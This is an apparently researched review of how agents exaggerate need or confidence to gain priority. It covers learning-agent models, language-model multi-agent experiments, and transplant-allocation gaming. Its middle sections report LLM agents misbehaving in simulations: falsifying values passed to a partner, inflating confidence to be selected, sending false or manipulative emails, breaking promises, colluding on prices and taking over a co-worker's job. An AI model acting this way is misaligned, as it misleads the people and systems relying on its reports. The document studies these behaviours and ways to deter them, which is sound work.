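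Slowly fading randomness produced full honesty when the two sides' interests were aligned, but eventually reduced the drone's payoff when they conflicted. A designer who doesn't know whether interests conflict therefore can't choose a learning schedule that is best in both cases. The general pattern held under several changes to the model, including a coordinator that has to learn the drone's habits but does so faster than the drone changes them. When some listeners took messages at face value, the drone also came to use words with their ordinary meanings. These results come from a very simple learner, and Calvano and colleagues consider their relevance to more complex learners plausible but unproven.

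### Who adapts, and how fast

These results seem to conflict with the 2020 experiment, in which a learning speaker greatly harmed its listeners by misleading them. The outcomes differ mainly because Blumenkamp and Prorok froze the listeners while the speaker trained for millions of steps, so a successful lie kept working. Calvano and colleagues let the coordinator revise how it interpreted messages before each new one, which soon made any lie ineffective. When Blumenkamp and Prorok unfroze the team, it recovered too.

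A listener that learns, but more slowly than the speaker, falls between these extremes. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that less information would get through to it. The speaker would keep adjusting to an interpretation that the listener was already abandoning, and its messages might grow more extreme until they meant nothing. Calvano and colleagues also cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan (2023) in which both sides learn and still exchange substantial information, so communication doesn't require a perfectly informed listener.

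Calvano and colleagues' coordinator knows the drone's current habits, but an intersection manager would have to learn what cars' messages mean. It sees only their claims of need, and could track how those claims relate to actual need only if audits or later events revealed the truth about some trips. If it updated its estimate once a year and car makers updated their software every month, the cars would have plenty of time to profit from each new exaggeration.

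The kind of conflict also matters. Vehicles at the crossing all want to go first whatever their need, so even a manager that adapted quickly would learn nothing from their reports. A learning vehicle would also learn to lie within a few dozen trips, because lying to a manager when the other vehicles are honest cuts the share of low-need trips on which it waits from 60 to 10 per cent.

### Training senders to be believed

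Some researchers have tried to build credibility into training. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines Markov signalling games, in which a sender sees the full situation but can't act, and a receiver acts but sees only part of it. Both learn, each with its own reward.

Their simplest example is a professor who writes letters about students to a recruiter. One student in three is strong. The recruiter gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from every hire. Three outcomes are of interest:

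| Professor's letters | Professor's average reward per student | Recruiter's average reward per student |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative, and the recruiter ignores them | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones | 2/3 | 0 |

In the last case, a recommended student is as likely to be strong as weak, so the recruiter is only just willing to hire. The professor lies as often as it can while the recruiter still follows its recommendations.

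Lin and colleagues added a signalling gradient and obedience constraints to ordinary training. The signalling gradient adjusts the sender's messages according to how they change the receiver's actions. The obedience constraints penalise the sender during training if the receiver would do better to treat a message as though it were a different one. With ordinary training, the recruiter ended up ignoring the professor's letters, and the signalling gradient alone didn't help. Adding the constraints led to the outcome that is best for the professor. An older method uses the receiver's estimates of value to guide the sender's training. It produced honest letters, but in effect it makes the sender serve the receiver's interests.

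The constraints made the professor credible but not honest. Lin and colleagues could make it more honest by requiring that the recruiter gain a certain amount from following the letters. They measured honesty as the difference between a strong student's chance of a favourable letter and a weak student's, which is 1 for honest letters and 0.5 for the professor's preferred ones. Stricter requirements and heavier penalties increased this difference. A manufacturer would have to accept such requirements when training its own cars, even though they would reduce what its customers gain from exaggerating. The method also needs access to the receiver's decision process during training. Lin and colleagues suggest using a simulated stand-in.

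*Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies how honest a sender chooses to be. The receiver collects apples on a grid of 100 cells and can see either about a tenth of the grid or about half. The sender sees everything and recommends each move. At the start of an episode, it commits to a probability of recommending the move best for the receiver, and the rest of the time it recommends the move best for itself. An angle measures the conflict between their interests. At 0 degrees the sender also wants only apples, at 90 degrees it wants only diamonds, and at 180 degrees it loses a point for every apple.

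| Angle between interests | Receiver sees a tenth: receiver / sender | Receiver sees half: receiver / sender |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 53.7 / 53.7 | 53.7 / 53.7 |
| 30° | 45.2 / 50.3 | 48.6 / 43.1 |
| 60° | 11.0 / 49.4 | 43.3 / 18.2 |
| 90° | −6.3 / 47.7 | 35.3 / −3.4 |
| Receiver alone | −20.8 | 11.7 |

A sender facing a poorly informed receiver typically learned to recommend only what suited itself. The receiver still followed much of this advice, because it did even worse without it. When the receiver could see half the grid, the sender gave honest advice more often, though less often as their interests diverged. A receiver with some information of its own can thus make a sender more honest without any penalty for lying. The receiver did far better than Sreenivas and Larson's formula for the sender's best strategy would suggest, perhaps because it could decide at every step whether to follow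 the advice. A crossing manager with a rough independent estimate of each car's need might have a similar effect, but it has no such estimate of who is on board.

This result depends largely on the sender's commitment. The receiver knows how often the sender has promised to favour it, and the sender can't break that promise within an episode. If a car announced that it exaggerates on one trip in ten, nobody could check that claim either.

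Sreenivas and Larson also let the sender charge for its advice by demanding a share of the receiver's reward. When their interests were reasonably close, the sender gave useful advice even to a poorly informed receiver, but it kept most of the benefit. At 30 degrees, with a receiver that saw a tenth of the grid, the sender's score rose from 50.3 to 83.1 and the receiver's fell from 45.2 to 3.4. Their combined score was lower with charges than without in all twelve combinations of angle and visibility tested, in some cases only slightly. One possible reason is that a receiver that turned down an offer got no advice.

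## Experiments with language-model agents

Unlike a reinforcement learning agent, a language model has already learned from human writing how people exaggerate, although its developers may also have trained it to be honest. Its behavior also depends on its instructions. An experimenter can tell it to deceive, or can give it a goal that deception would serve without specifying how to pursue it. Most of the experiments below took the second approach, as does a car owner who asks only to get home quickly.

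### A drone that passes on what it sees

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated two drones exploring a grid. One drone, the relay, sees the whole map. Its partner sees nothing and can communicate with the coordinator only through the relay. In each round, the coordinator picks four cells and tells the relay what each is worth: −1 for a hazard, or 0, 1 or 2. The relay passes the cells and their values to its partner, which chooses one to explore. The relay then chooses from the rest.

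Each drone's first goal was to maximise the team's total score, and its second was to maximise its own score without reducing the team's. The researchers report that they gave no instruction to deceive. Over eight runs of four rounds each, 72 of the 128 values that the relay passed on (56 per cent) were false. The share of false values in each run ranged from 37.5 to 75 per cent. The most common changes were from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 2.

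In each round of one example run, one cell was worth 2, one was worth 1, and the others were worth less. The relay told the truth about these lower-value cells.

| Round | What the relay said the 2 was worth | What the relay said the 1 was worth | Partner's score | Relay's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The relay finished with 8 points and its partner with 4. If the relay had been honest, its partner would have taken the better cell each time and finished with 8 points to the relay's 4. The team's total would have been 12 either way, so an agent that put the team first and itself second would do best to lie as the relay did. At the two-vehicle crossing, by contrast, a false claim can make a patient wait for a commuter, which raises the total harm. The experiment doesn't show whether the relay would have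 lied if lying had lowered the team's total.

The experiment also can't separate lies from mistakes. The relay had the same two goals in all eight runs, so there is no comparison with a relay whose only goal was to help the team. Mistakes are unlikely to explain the run in the table, because all eight false values helped the relay. But Huang and colleagues picked that run as an illustration, so some of the 72 false values may still have been copying errors.

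Another experiment in the same study shows that language models can distort messages even when they have no score of their own to protect. One agent summarised a technical report on a product, another turned the summary into an advertisement, and a third polished the advertisement without seeing the report. GPT-5 then rated the distortion from 1 (none) to 10 (fabrication), and the average for each of five products was between 5.7 and 7.3. The researchers counted 61 distortions, including 32 omissions and 24 exaggerations. Advertisements are supposed to persuade, and copying four whole numbers is much easier than writing one, so honest errors were probably rarer in the drone experiment, although it had no control group to measure how much rarer.

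### The same player with and without a selfish goal

Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, did make this kind of comparison, using the party game Werewolf. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who kill one player each night. The other six form the village team. One of them, the Seer, can learn one player's role each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect one player from attack. During the day everyone talks and then votes to expel a suspect. The Seer's knowledge helps the village only if the Seer shares it, but the werewolves then learn whom to kill.

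The researchers changed one player's goal at a time. The goal was for the player's own team to win, for the player only to stay alive, or for the opposing team to win. They ran 30 games for each combination of goal, role and model, using Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini. The table shows how often players shared their private information.

| Player's goal | Seer's statements that revealed its role or findings | Doctor's statements that revealed its role or whom it had protected |
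|---|---|---|
| Help its own team | 53% | 44% |
| Stay alive | 37% | 34% |
| Help the other team | 45% | 42% |

Players whose only goal was to survive told the others less. The share of nights on which the Doctor protected itself also rose, from 6 to 38 per cent with Qwen and from 15 to 70 per cent with Gemma, with smaller increases for the other two models. A single self-interested player on the village team lowered the team's chance of winning by about 14 percentage points on average, although with only 30 games per combination the drop was statistically significant in just a few cases. Sharing less didn't significantly improve the player's own chance of survival.

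These players had instructions to be selfish but none to keep quiet, so their concealment followed from the goal. When Fauchard and colleagues sorted the models' private reasoning by similarity, the groups largely matched the players' goals, but the players' public messages revealed little about those goals. Other players, or a manager that saw only the messages, would therefore have had trouble telling which agents were selfish. The private reasoning may have been easy to sort partly because it repeated the goal in the prompt.

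Werewolf is a game of deception, and a model trained on text about it will have learned that players are expected to hide things. The results may therefore overstate how much a selfish goal would change a model's behaviour in a setting where people expect honesty.

### Stated confidence as a way to get selected

In the most carefully controlled experiment, reported in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would overstate their confidence to get their answers used. When several agents work on a task, a coordinator often asks each how sure it is and uses the most confident answers, so an agent that wants its answer used has a reason to exaggerate.

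Six agents competed to supply documents for each of 200 web searches. Two ran on Qwen3-8B, two on Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent stated the probability that what it had found was relevant, and a coordinator selected the two agents that reported the highest probabilities. The researchers first recorded each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence. They then held these fixed and asked the same model for a final probability under three sets of conditions, collecting 1,200 reports under each set.

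| What was at stake | Average change in stated confidence, compared with nothing at stake | Agents below the cut-off that moved above it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% |
| A benefit for being selected | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| The same benefit, plus a score for accuracy | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The first row shows the control condition, which the drone experiment lacked. When nothing was at stake, the agents' final figures still differed from their initial ones by 0.185 on average, which means much of what they reported was noise, but the noise never moved an agent above the cut-off. Once selection brought a benefit, nearly every agent that had been below the cut-off reported confidence high enough to pass. The agents had been told what they would gain from being selected, but had not been told to exaggerate.

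There were still only two places, so most of the agents that passed the old cut-off could not have been selected if they had all exaggerated. The same problem arises when all vehicles report high need.

### Why an accuracy score is not enough

The score in the third row is a standard tool for getting honest forecasts. It is based on the Brier score, which pays an agent 1 − (r − y)², where r is the stated probability and y is 1 if the document turns out to be relevant and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an agent believes that the probability is q. Its expected score is then

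1 − q(1 − r)² − (1 − q)r²,

which is highest when r = q. If the agent overstates its confidence by d, so that r = q + d, the expected score falls by exactly d². An agent that cares only about its score should therefore tell the truth.

Now suppose that being selected is worth b to the agent, and that the score has a weight of η. If exaggerating by d is enough to get the agent selected, the exaggeration pays whenever

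b > ηd².

An agent gets the full benefit of selection as soon as its report crosses the cut-off, but the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny. For example, an agent with a belief of 0.60 that reports 0.70 loses only 0.01 from its score if the weight is 1. If selection is worth 1, the weight would have to be at least 100 to deter it. Deterring an agent that needed to exaggerate by only 0.01 would take a weight of at least 10,000. Whatever weight the designer chooses, some agents will be close enough to the cut-off to gain by lying.

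Zhou and colleagues set both the benefit and the weight at 1. No agent can exaggerate by more than 1, so every agent that could cross the cut-off stood to gain by doing so. Yet almost half of the agents below the cut-off did not cross it. The score made them more honest than was in their own interest, perhaps because they misjudged the payoffs or because their training favoured honest answers.

The agents were less honest in another version of the experiment, where they could use a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report. The tool did not identify the best report, and the model still chose which one to make. With the same benefit and accuracy score, 75.3 per cent of agents now crossed the cut-off. The prompts also differed, so the tool may not explain the whole increase. But one would expect an increase if some models had been honest only because they hadn't worked out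 that lying would raise their expected payoff.

### Removing the reward for exaggeration

The simplest remedy is to take back what an agent gains from being selected. Under a rule that the computer scientist Craig Boutilier proposed in 2011, the coordinator deducts the value of selection from each selected agent and then pays every agent its accuracy score. An agent's net gain then depends only on its score, so it does best by reporting honestly.

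Zhou and colleagues' own rule keeps both of these parts and adds two more. It works as follows:

1. The coordinator selects agents according to their reports and deducts the value of selection from those it selects.
2. It charges each selected agent for the opportunity that the others lose, as the VCG rule does.
3. It audits a random 30 per cent of answers, including those from agents it didn't select.
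4. An audited agent receives its accuracy score and, if it was selected and its answer was relevant, a further payment. The coordinator divides both by 0.3, so that on average they are worth as much as if it had audited everyone.

Suppose there is one place, worth 1. An agent believes its answer has a 0.60 chance of being relevant, and its rival reports 0.65. If the agent reports 0.70, it wins the place. It can then expect 0.60 from the payment for a relevant answer, but it pays a charge of 0.65 and loses 0.01 from its score, so lying leaves it 0.06 worse off on average.

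| Rule | Gain from reporting 0.70 instead of 0.60 |
|---|---|
| Benefit of selection only | +1.00 |
| Benefit and accuracy score | +0.99 |
| Benefit deducted, accuracy score paid | −0.01 |
| Zhou and colleagues' rule | −0.06 |

An agent that lies does worse under both of the last two rules, but under the simpler one the loss is so small that the agent could easily overlook it. The full rule's extra parts are meant to help agents that calculate imperfectly.

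When the models could use the payoff tool, both rules worked well. Under the simpler rule, the average report was within 0.007 of the agent's initial confidence, and 2.1 per cent of agents crossed the cut-off. Under the full rule, the figures were 0.014 and 0.8 per cent. The coordinator selected the same agents in the same order as it would have with honest reports 92.5 per cent of the time under the simpler rule and 85.5 per cent under the full rule. The full rule therefore had no clear overall advantage in these experiments with language models.

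The full rule did better when the researchers replaced the models with a program that picked the report with the highest payoff, after adding random errors to its calculations. With moderate errors, a lie or mistake changed who was selected in 18.6 per cent of cases under the simpler rule and 11.2 per cent under the full one. The researchers used the same kind of program to test how much damage strategic reports could do. Six specialist agents diagnosed 50 faulty databases, and the coordinator passed on the two most confident diagnoses. The success rate was 50 per cent when agents benefited only from being selected, 63 per cent when they also received an accuracy score, and 91 per cent under the full rule, which made every report honest.

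These results show that a language model will usually choose an honest report when it can see that honesty gives it the best outcome. Zhou and colleagues tested both remedies only with the tool, so they didn't show that a model would work this out for itself. A designer could supply such a tool along with the rule, but an owner could also give a car a tool that looks for weaknesses in the rule.

### From confidence to need

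An agent that overstates its confidence acts much like a vehicle that overstates its need, but the remedy for the agent is hard to apply to the vehicle. The remedy takes back the value of being selected, so the coordinator has to know exactly what selection is worth to each agent. Zhou and colleagues could set that value at 1 because they had invented the benefit. At the crossing, the value of going first depends on a vehicle's need, which is what the manager is trying to find out.

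Small errors in this value make the coordinator much less accurate. In a test where a program again chose the reports, a 5 per cent difference between the real benefit and the assumed one reduced the share of cases in which the coordinator selected the right agents in the right order from 100 per cent to about 15 per cent under the simpler rule and 46.5 per cent under the full one.

Claims about a passenger are also harder to audit. Anyone can check whether a document answers a question, even if the coordinator didn't use it, but to check a claim about a passenger, the manager would need access to the car or to medical records. If audits are rare, each one has to carry a large payment or penalty. When Zhou and colleagues audited a tenth of answers instead of all of them, the payments varied 15 times as much in the web searches and 30 times as much in the database task. In just over half of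 the rounds, they audited nobody. An owner who dislikes risk might refuse to join such a scheme even if it was fair on average.

False claims of need may be easier to deter when need is all-or-nothing. A car either has a patient on board or it doesn't, so a false claim is a large error and can carry a large penalty. When need is a matter of degree, small exaggerations remain a problem. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, a drone that reports a battery level of 18 per cent instead of 20 risks almost no penalty and may still move ahead of another drone.

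### Asking for more than a fair share

Huang and colleagues had five agents compete for computing power on a shared server that could supply 20 units. In each of five rounds, every agent asked for between 2 and 8 units. If the requests totaled more than 20, the server multiplied each one by (20/total)².

Suppose all five agents ask for 4 units and receive them. If one raises its request to 8, the total requested becomes 24, and that agent gets 5.6 units while the others get 2.8 each. Asking for the maximum is each agent's best choice whatever the others do, but if all five do so, each receives only 2 units. Although a request for computing power isn't a false statement, the server treats it as evidence of need, and agents have the same incentive to exaggerate as at the crossing.

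The researchers tried three prompts. One told agents to put their own results first and avoiding an overload second, another reversed the order, and a third gave both goals without ranking them. The last two reduced the overload, but none eliminated it, even though the agents saw the effects after every round. Some agents kept their requests high and left the others to cut back. Telling agents to consider the group can therefore help, but it didn't make up for a rule that rewarded excessive requests.

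In a different scenario, two agents representing refugee camps each asked a coordinating agent, in ordinary language, for an emergency airdrop of food. Camp A's agent knew that floodwater was contaminating the camp's food and would make it inedible within 12 hours. Camp B's agent knew that a quarantine would cut off deliveries by land in 24 hours, for at least two weeks. Both reported the essential facts and then added to them. Camp A's agent described the food as already contaminated and said it had gathered data on similar emergencies, though it had been given no such data. Camp B's agent said that its supplies were dwindling rapidly, which its information did not mention.

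The coordinating agent chose Camp B, partly because its records showed that Camp A had more food, but it did not consider that this food was about to become useless. It also didn't ask either camp for evidence or check whether its records were still accurate. Huang and colleagues describe only one such case, which can't be used to estimate how often agents embellish their needs, but it does show that a listener can make a bad decision even when it has the decisive facts and they are true.

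Agents can also have good reason to hide a need. In a bargaining experiment, a supplier and a buyer had up to ten rounds to agree on a price. The product cost the supplier $40 in one setting and $70 in the other, and the buyer would pay at most $120 or $150. When the supplier learned the buyer's limit and also that the buyer was in a hurry and had no other supplier, it captured up to 56 per cent of the available gain in the first setting and up to 68 per cent in the second. More knowledge did not always help the supplier, because in the second setting the two almost never reached a deal when it knew about the buyer's urgency but not the limit. The researchers ran each version only three times, so the exact pattern may be due to chance.

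### False statements in a simulated market

In these experiments, the researchers built the conflict around a particular choice. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) looked for false and manipulative messages in a longer, less directed simulation. Agents, usually four at a time, each ran a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year. They started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2 and competed for the same customers. They could send each other emails, money or goods.

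The agents were instructed to run the business profitably. The researchers searched the 52 of 58 sets of instructions that they could read and found nothing about deception or collusion. The 20 simulations involved 13 models from several companies and produced 2,583 emails between agents.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the emails, and a program checked their factual claims against the simulator's records. Together they classed 12.6 per cent of emails as misaligned, meaning they made a false factual claim, tried to manipulate the recipient, proposed collusion or made a threat. Such emails appeared in every simulation. Two other models repeated the analysis and got 11.5 and 10.4 per cent.

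About 65 per cent of the misaligned emails, or roughly one in twelve of all emails, contained false factual claims. Most of these claims were about things the sender said it had done, such as paying a bill or sending goods. Exaggerated need would come under manipulation, a category that includes false urgency. Manipulation and threats together made up about 14 per cent of the misaligned emails, or less than 2 per cent of all emails. This market therefore provides much more evidence about false accounts of past actions than about false claims of need.

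It is also unclear how many of the false statements were lies. Li and colleagues examined summaries of the agents' reasoning before the emails. The main analysis found reasoning that showed an intention to mislead in none of 131 cases of false factual claims, while the two other models found it in 4 of 127 and 5 of 105. However, the main analysis found 69 emails that looked harmless although the sender's reasoning showed that it knew it was misrepresenting something. The summaries leave out part of the reasoning, so all of these numbers may be too low.

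Carelessness could explain many of the errors. The agents could look up every payment in a bank ledger, and in 73 per cent of false claims about payments, the agent had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. A false message does the recipient the same harm whether it is a mistake or a lie. A fine gives an agent a reason to stop lying, but to avoid careless errors it has to check its records before it writes.

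Emails seemed more likely to be misaligned when the sender was short of stock. When an agent's stock was in the lowest quarter of its range, the odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high, which would raise a 12 per cent chance to about 18 per cent. An agent short of stock depends on others for supplies, which gives it a motive to mislead them. It may also be too busy to check its facts, and the data can't separate the two explanations. The link was weaker when the other two models classified the emails, and no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. Falling revenue had no detectable effect.

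The odds of an agent sending a misaligned email to another agent were also 1.65 times as high if that agent had recently sent one to it. Misconduct became less common as the year went on, with the odds falling by about a tenth every 30 days. Reputation theory predicts that misconduct would rise near the end, when an agent has little future business to lose. Individual agents misbehaved less over time, so the decline wasn't only due to the worst offenders going bankrupt. The agents may have settled into routines, or not planned far enough ahead to take advantage of the last few weeks.

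The share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 per cent across models. Models that earned more when they ran a business alone were no more or less likely to send such emails, and the researchers found no sign that stronger models took particular advantage of weaker ones.

Capability may matter more when a model has to notice a chance to gain. In a simulated warehouse, Huang and colleagues assigned one agent to pack goods and penalised it for every second it was idle. GPT-4o mini waited for goods to arrive in all ten runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash took over a co-worker's job in nine of ten to avoid the penalty. Neither model had to lie, but the contrast suggests that a weaker model's good behaviour under a bad rule may not carry over to a model that responds more readily to rewards.

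### Promises and agreements

The vending-machine agents also did not keep many of their promises. Li and colleagues checked promises to send money or goods against the simulator's records and found that agents kept 31.5 per cent of those made in ordinary emails and 56.9 per cent of those made in misaligned emails. All four models that had made enough promises of both kinds to compare showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, kept 83 per cent of its promises in misaligned emails and 29 per cent in the others.

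A promise to deliver goods isn't self-committing in Farrell and Rabin's sense, since a seller that has already been paid does better to keep the goods. That could explain why agents broke so many promises, although they may also have forgotten them or run out of stock. Promises in misaligned emails were more reliable, so a misleading email wasn't a sign that the sender would break its promises. The incentive to keep the goods doesn't explain this difference, but many of those emails may have proposed specific deals that the sender wanted to complete.

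Agents sometimes keep an agreement even when breaking it would earn them more. Huang and colleagues had three agents sell identical goods that cost them $10 each. In each of ten rounds, the sellers set their prices and exchanged non-binding messages. The seller with the lowest price won the sale, and tied sellers split the profit. In one run, all three agreed on a price of $15 in the first round and were still charging it in the tenth. Each earned about $1.67 per round, a third of the $5 profit. In the last round, a seller could have cut its price to $14 and made $4 with no risk of retaliation.

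The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed high. None of the prompts mentioned collusion. With a basic prompt to maximise their profits, the sellers colluded in one of five runs. They colluded in none of five when the prompt also included advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five when it included both that advice and a patient, reward-seeking personality. With so few runs, the differences between prompts may be due to chance.

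The sellers used friendly messages to agree on a price, at their customers' expense. Peer prediction and similar methods, in which agents check each other's reports, work less well when agents coordinate like this. Competing cars, for example, might agree to confirm each other's reported emergencies.

In another experiment, agents used queue priority to build an alliance. Three agents, A, B and C, queued in that order for a computer with 20 hours of cheap time. Each had a ten-hour job in two stages. After finishing a stage, an agent went to the back of the queue and could move one of the others to the front. A used this power after its first stage in four of six trials, each time moving C ahead of B. In one case its reasoning included the phrase "Creating an ally". C often moved A to the front in return.

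When moving another agent up the queue was free, A and C tended to use up the cheap hours, and B couldn't finish its job. When it cost $80, A and C helped each other only briefly, and B failed this way less often. All three agents had the same need, so the favours couldn't give priority to the one that needed it most. Unlike karma, the favours mostly passed between A and C, and B had nothing to offer that would have moved it up the queue.

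## Field evidence: claims of urgency in transplant lists and traffic signals

A donated liver or heart should go to the patient with the greatest need. Each patient's transplant centre knows the most about that patient's condition, but it also wants the organ for that patient. This puts it in much the same position as a car that reports its owner's need at a crossing. Traffic signals that turn green for emergency vehicles pose the same problem in a simpler form.

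Transplant lists and traffic signals provide the closest field evidence, because real claims determine who goes first and records sometimes show afterwards how great the need was. But people made all of these claims, so the records can't show whether AI agents in real use inflate their needs, or how often. The experiments in which language-model agents misled each other were simulations.

The comparison has other limits. A doctor usually has to fill a hospital bed, perform a procedure or sign a false record to exaggerate a patient's need, while a car can send a false message with almost no effort. Hospitals also make their decisions separately, whereas one software update could change the claims of every car a manufacturer has sold. Exaggeration could therefore spread more easily among machines than among hospitals, unless manufacturers design the machines to report accurately.

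### A bed in intensive care

Until 1 March 2002, US patients waiting for a liver transplant ranked ahead of others if they were in intensive care. Within intensive care, a coarse clinical score decided the order, then time spent there. Centres in the donor's area were offered the liver first, and about three-quarters of livers stayed in that area. A centre competing with others nearby could therefore lose a liver by keeping its patient on an ordinary ward.

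Sandhu and Goldberg write in *Update on Organ Allocation and Liver Transplantation* (2025) that some centres set up intensive care units solely to get organs faster. In the best-known case, the Chicago Tribune reported that some of the University of Illinois's intensive-care patients were spending weekends at home. One was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. Medicare eventually fined the university $2 million.

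Snyder (2010), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, used the 2002 reform to look for similar behaviour nationwide. After the reform, being in intensive care no longer affected a patient's priority, so centres had no reason to use it to move patients up the list. Snyder compared the 5,221 transplants in the year before the reform with the 5,368 in the year after. The share of recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4 to 13.4 per cent. Yet recipients were sicker on average, with the mean severity score rising from 18.3 to 20.0.

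The fall was much larger where centres competed. Of the 50 areas, 23 had one centre and 27 had several.

| Area | Recipients from intensive care: before | After | Average severity score of those patients: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One centre | 13.8% | 10.4% | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% | 26.0 | 31.3 |

After the reform, 14 per cent of recipients in areas with several centres came from intensive care. That share would have been about 23 per cent if it had fallen only as much as it did in areas with one centre. Each additional centre in an area was associated with a further fall of 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on which other differences between areas Snyder controlled for. Before the reform, intensive-care patients in competitive areas were also less sick than those elsewhere, but this gap disappeared afterwards. This evidence was weaker because the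 result was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

Snyder found no sign that the manipulation sent livers to the wrong patients. If centres had used intensive care to push healthier patients ahead of sicker ones, recipients should have become noticeably sicker after the reform in areas with more centres. The estimated effect was close to zero. At most, each extra centre raised the average score by about 0.66 points, which Snyder equated to a 0.3 per cent change in expected one-year survival.

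Snyder's explanation is that each centre moved its own sickest patients into intensive care, so the centres' efforts largely cancelled out. When everyone at the crossing exaggerates, the reports carry no information, but the liver system kept some because centres seem to have put their neediest patients first and a clinical score still ranked the patients in intensive care.

A comparison between areas can't detect a distortion that was equally common everywhere. Even a centre with no local rivals had some reason to exaggerate, because a liver could leave the area if no patient there needed continuous medical care. Snyder also warns that the results don't prove competition caused the manipulation, since areas with several centres may differ in other ways. And even if the right patients received the livers, hospitals used costly intensive-care beds to keep their patients' places in the queue.

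### What blood tests changed

The reform based priority on the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which combines blood-test results for bilirubin, creatinine and how slowly the blood clots. The earlier score had relied partly on doctors' judgement, for example of how much fluid had collected in a patient's abdomen. Snyder mentions a widespread belief that most centres rated the fluid as severe in almost everyone, although no data exist to confirm it. If so, the rating did little to separate the sickest patients from the rest.

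Sandhu and Goldberg report that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first year of the new system. Blood tests are much harder to manipulate than a bed assignment, but records of treatment can still affect the score. Dialysis lowers creatinine, which would make a patient with failing kidneys look healthier. *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver Disease (MELD) diagnostics* explains that the calculation therefore assumes a creatinine level of 4.0 mg/dl for anyone who has had at least two dialysis sessions in the past week. In the original formula, this adds almost 7 points compared with a measured level of 2.0, but a blood test can't confirm that the sessions were necessary. The US version in use since July 2023 caps creatinine at 3.0, which reduces the effect.

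The score also underestimates the danger of some conditions, such as liver cancer, so patients with them can qualify for extra points. Sandhu and Goldberg report that the points gave too much priority to cancer patients, who were less likely than others to die while waiting. Cancer patients now must wait six months for the points. The original rule would have favoured these patients too much even if every report had been accurate.

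### Treatments that raise priority

Heart allocation had similar problems. Snyder cites a 2004 study by Scanlon and colleagues, which found that areas with more heart centres had a higher share of patients in the most urgent category. The link disappeared after a 1999 reform made that category less subjective.

Since October 2018, adult heart patients have been assigned one of six statuses, from 1 (most urgent) to 6. A patient's status depends partly on which device supports the heart. An intra-aortic balloon pump, which inflates and deflates inside the main artery to help the heart pump blood, can place a patient in status 2. Patients with a long-term implanted pump and no complications are usually in status 4.

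In *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) call the resulting problem the "device game". They cite a 2020 study by Huckaby and colleagues, in which the share of patients supported by a balloon pump before transplant rose from 7.0 to 24.9 per cent after the change. *The Impact of the New Heart Allocation Policy* also found more use of balloon pumps than expected, and fewer patients on intravenous heart drugs.

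An inspector could have caught a false report by discovering that a patient listed as being in intensive care was out at dinner. When a centre inserts a pump to gain priority, the record is accurate, but the patient may not have needed the pump. Verifiable disclosure fails here because the centre can create the evidence by changing the patient's treatment, just as a drone could run down its battery before joining the queue for a charger.

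Death rates provide the best evidence that centres gave balloon pumps to less urgent patients. Carmack and Messick (2023) recount in *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* that commenters predicted this before the 2018 system launched, because balloon pumps are easier to insert than other devices. The committee kept the pumps in status 2 anyway, since patients who had them died while waiting about as often as others in that status. By 2022, the death rate of patients with balloon pumps was closer to that of status 3. Doctors had probably begun to use the pumps on less sick patients, although better care may also have helped some survive.

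Carmack and Messick's proposal would require centres to show that intravenous drugs had failed before they used a pump. Between 65 and 83 per cent of 2,206 earlier status 2 registrations with a balloon pump would not have met this requirement, depending on which records the analysts used. Some of those pumps may still have been necessary. The old rule didn't require centres to try the drugs first, so they had less reason to do so or to record it.

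*Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients with restrictive, hypertrophic, or congenital cardiomyopathies* describes a more suspicious pattern. Most of these patients joined the list in status 4, but they tended to be in status 2 when they received a heart, apparently because of balloon pumps. There had been concern that the treatments used to rank patients generally do not benefit some people with these conditions.

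Doctors may also have good reasons to choose a pump. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* notes that they can insert one through an artery near the shoulder, which lets the patient walk and exercise while waiting. Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor who uses a device to raise a patient's status may be correcting for a rule that underestimates how ill the patient is.

*Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* found that fewer high-urgency patients died or deteriorated on the waiting list after 2018, while three-year survival after transplant stayed about the same. It excluded patients on machines that take over the work of the heart and lungs. Patients listed after the change were also more often on mechanical support and had more signs of severe illness before surgery. The study's most obvious explanation is that the new system gave priority to sicker patients, as its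 designers intended. But good survival doesn't rule out gaming, because a patient who receives an unnecessary pump and then a heart a week later also counts as a survivor.

An unnecessary pump can harm the patient through bleeding or reduced blood flow to the abdominal organs. It can also make patients in lower statuses wait longer. Colvin, Smith and colleagues found in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* that adult transplants from status 2 rose from 1,435 in 2020 to 2,277 in 2024, while those from status 4 fell from 737 to 490. They attribute the growth in high-urgency listings to centres using devices to improve access to transplants.

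### Closing one route

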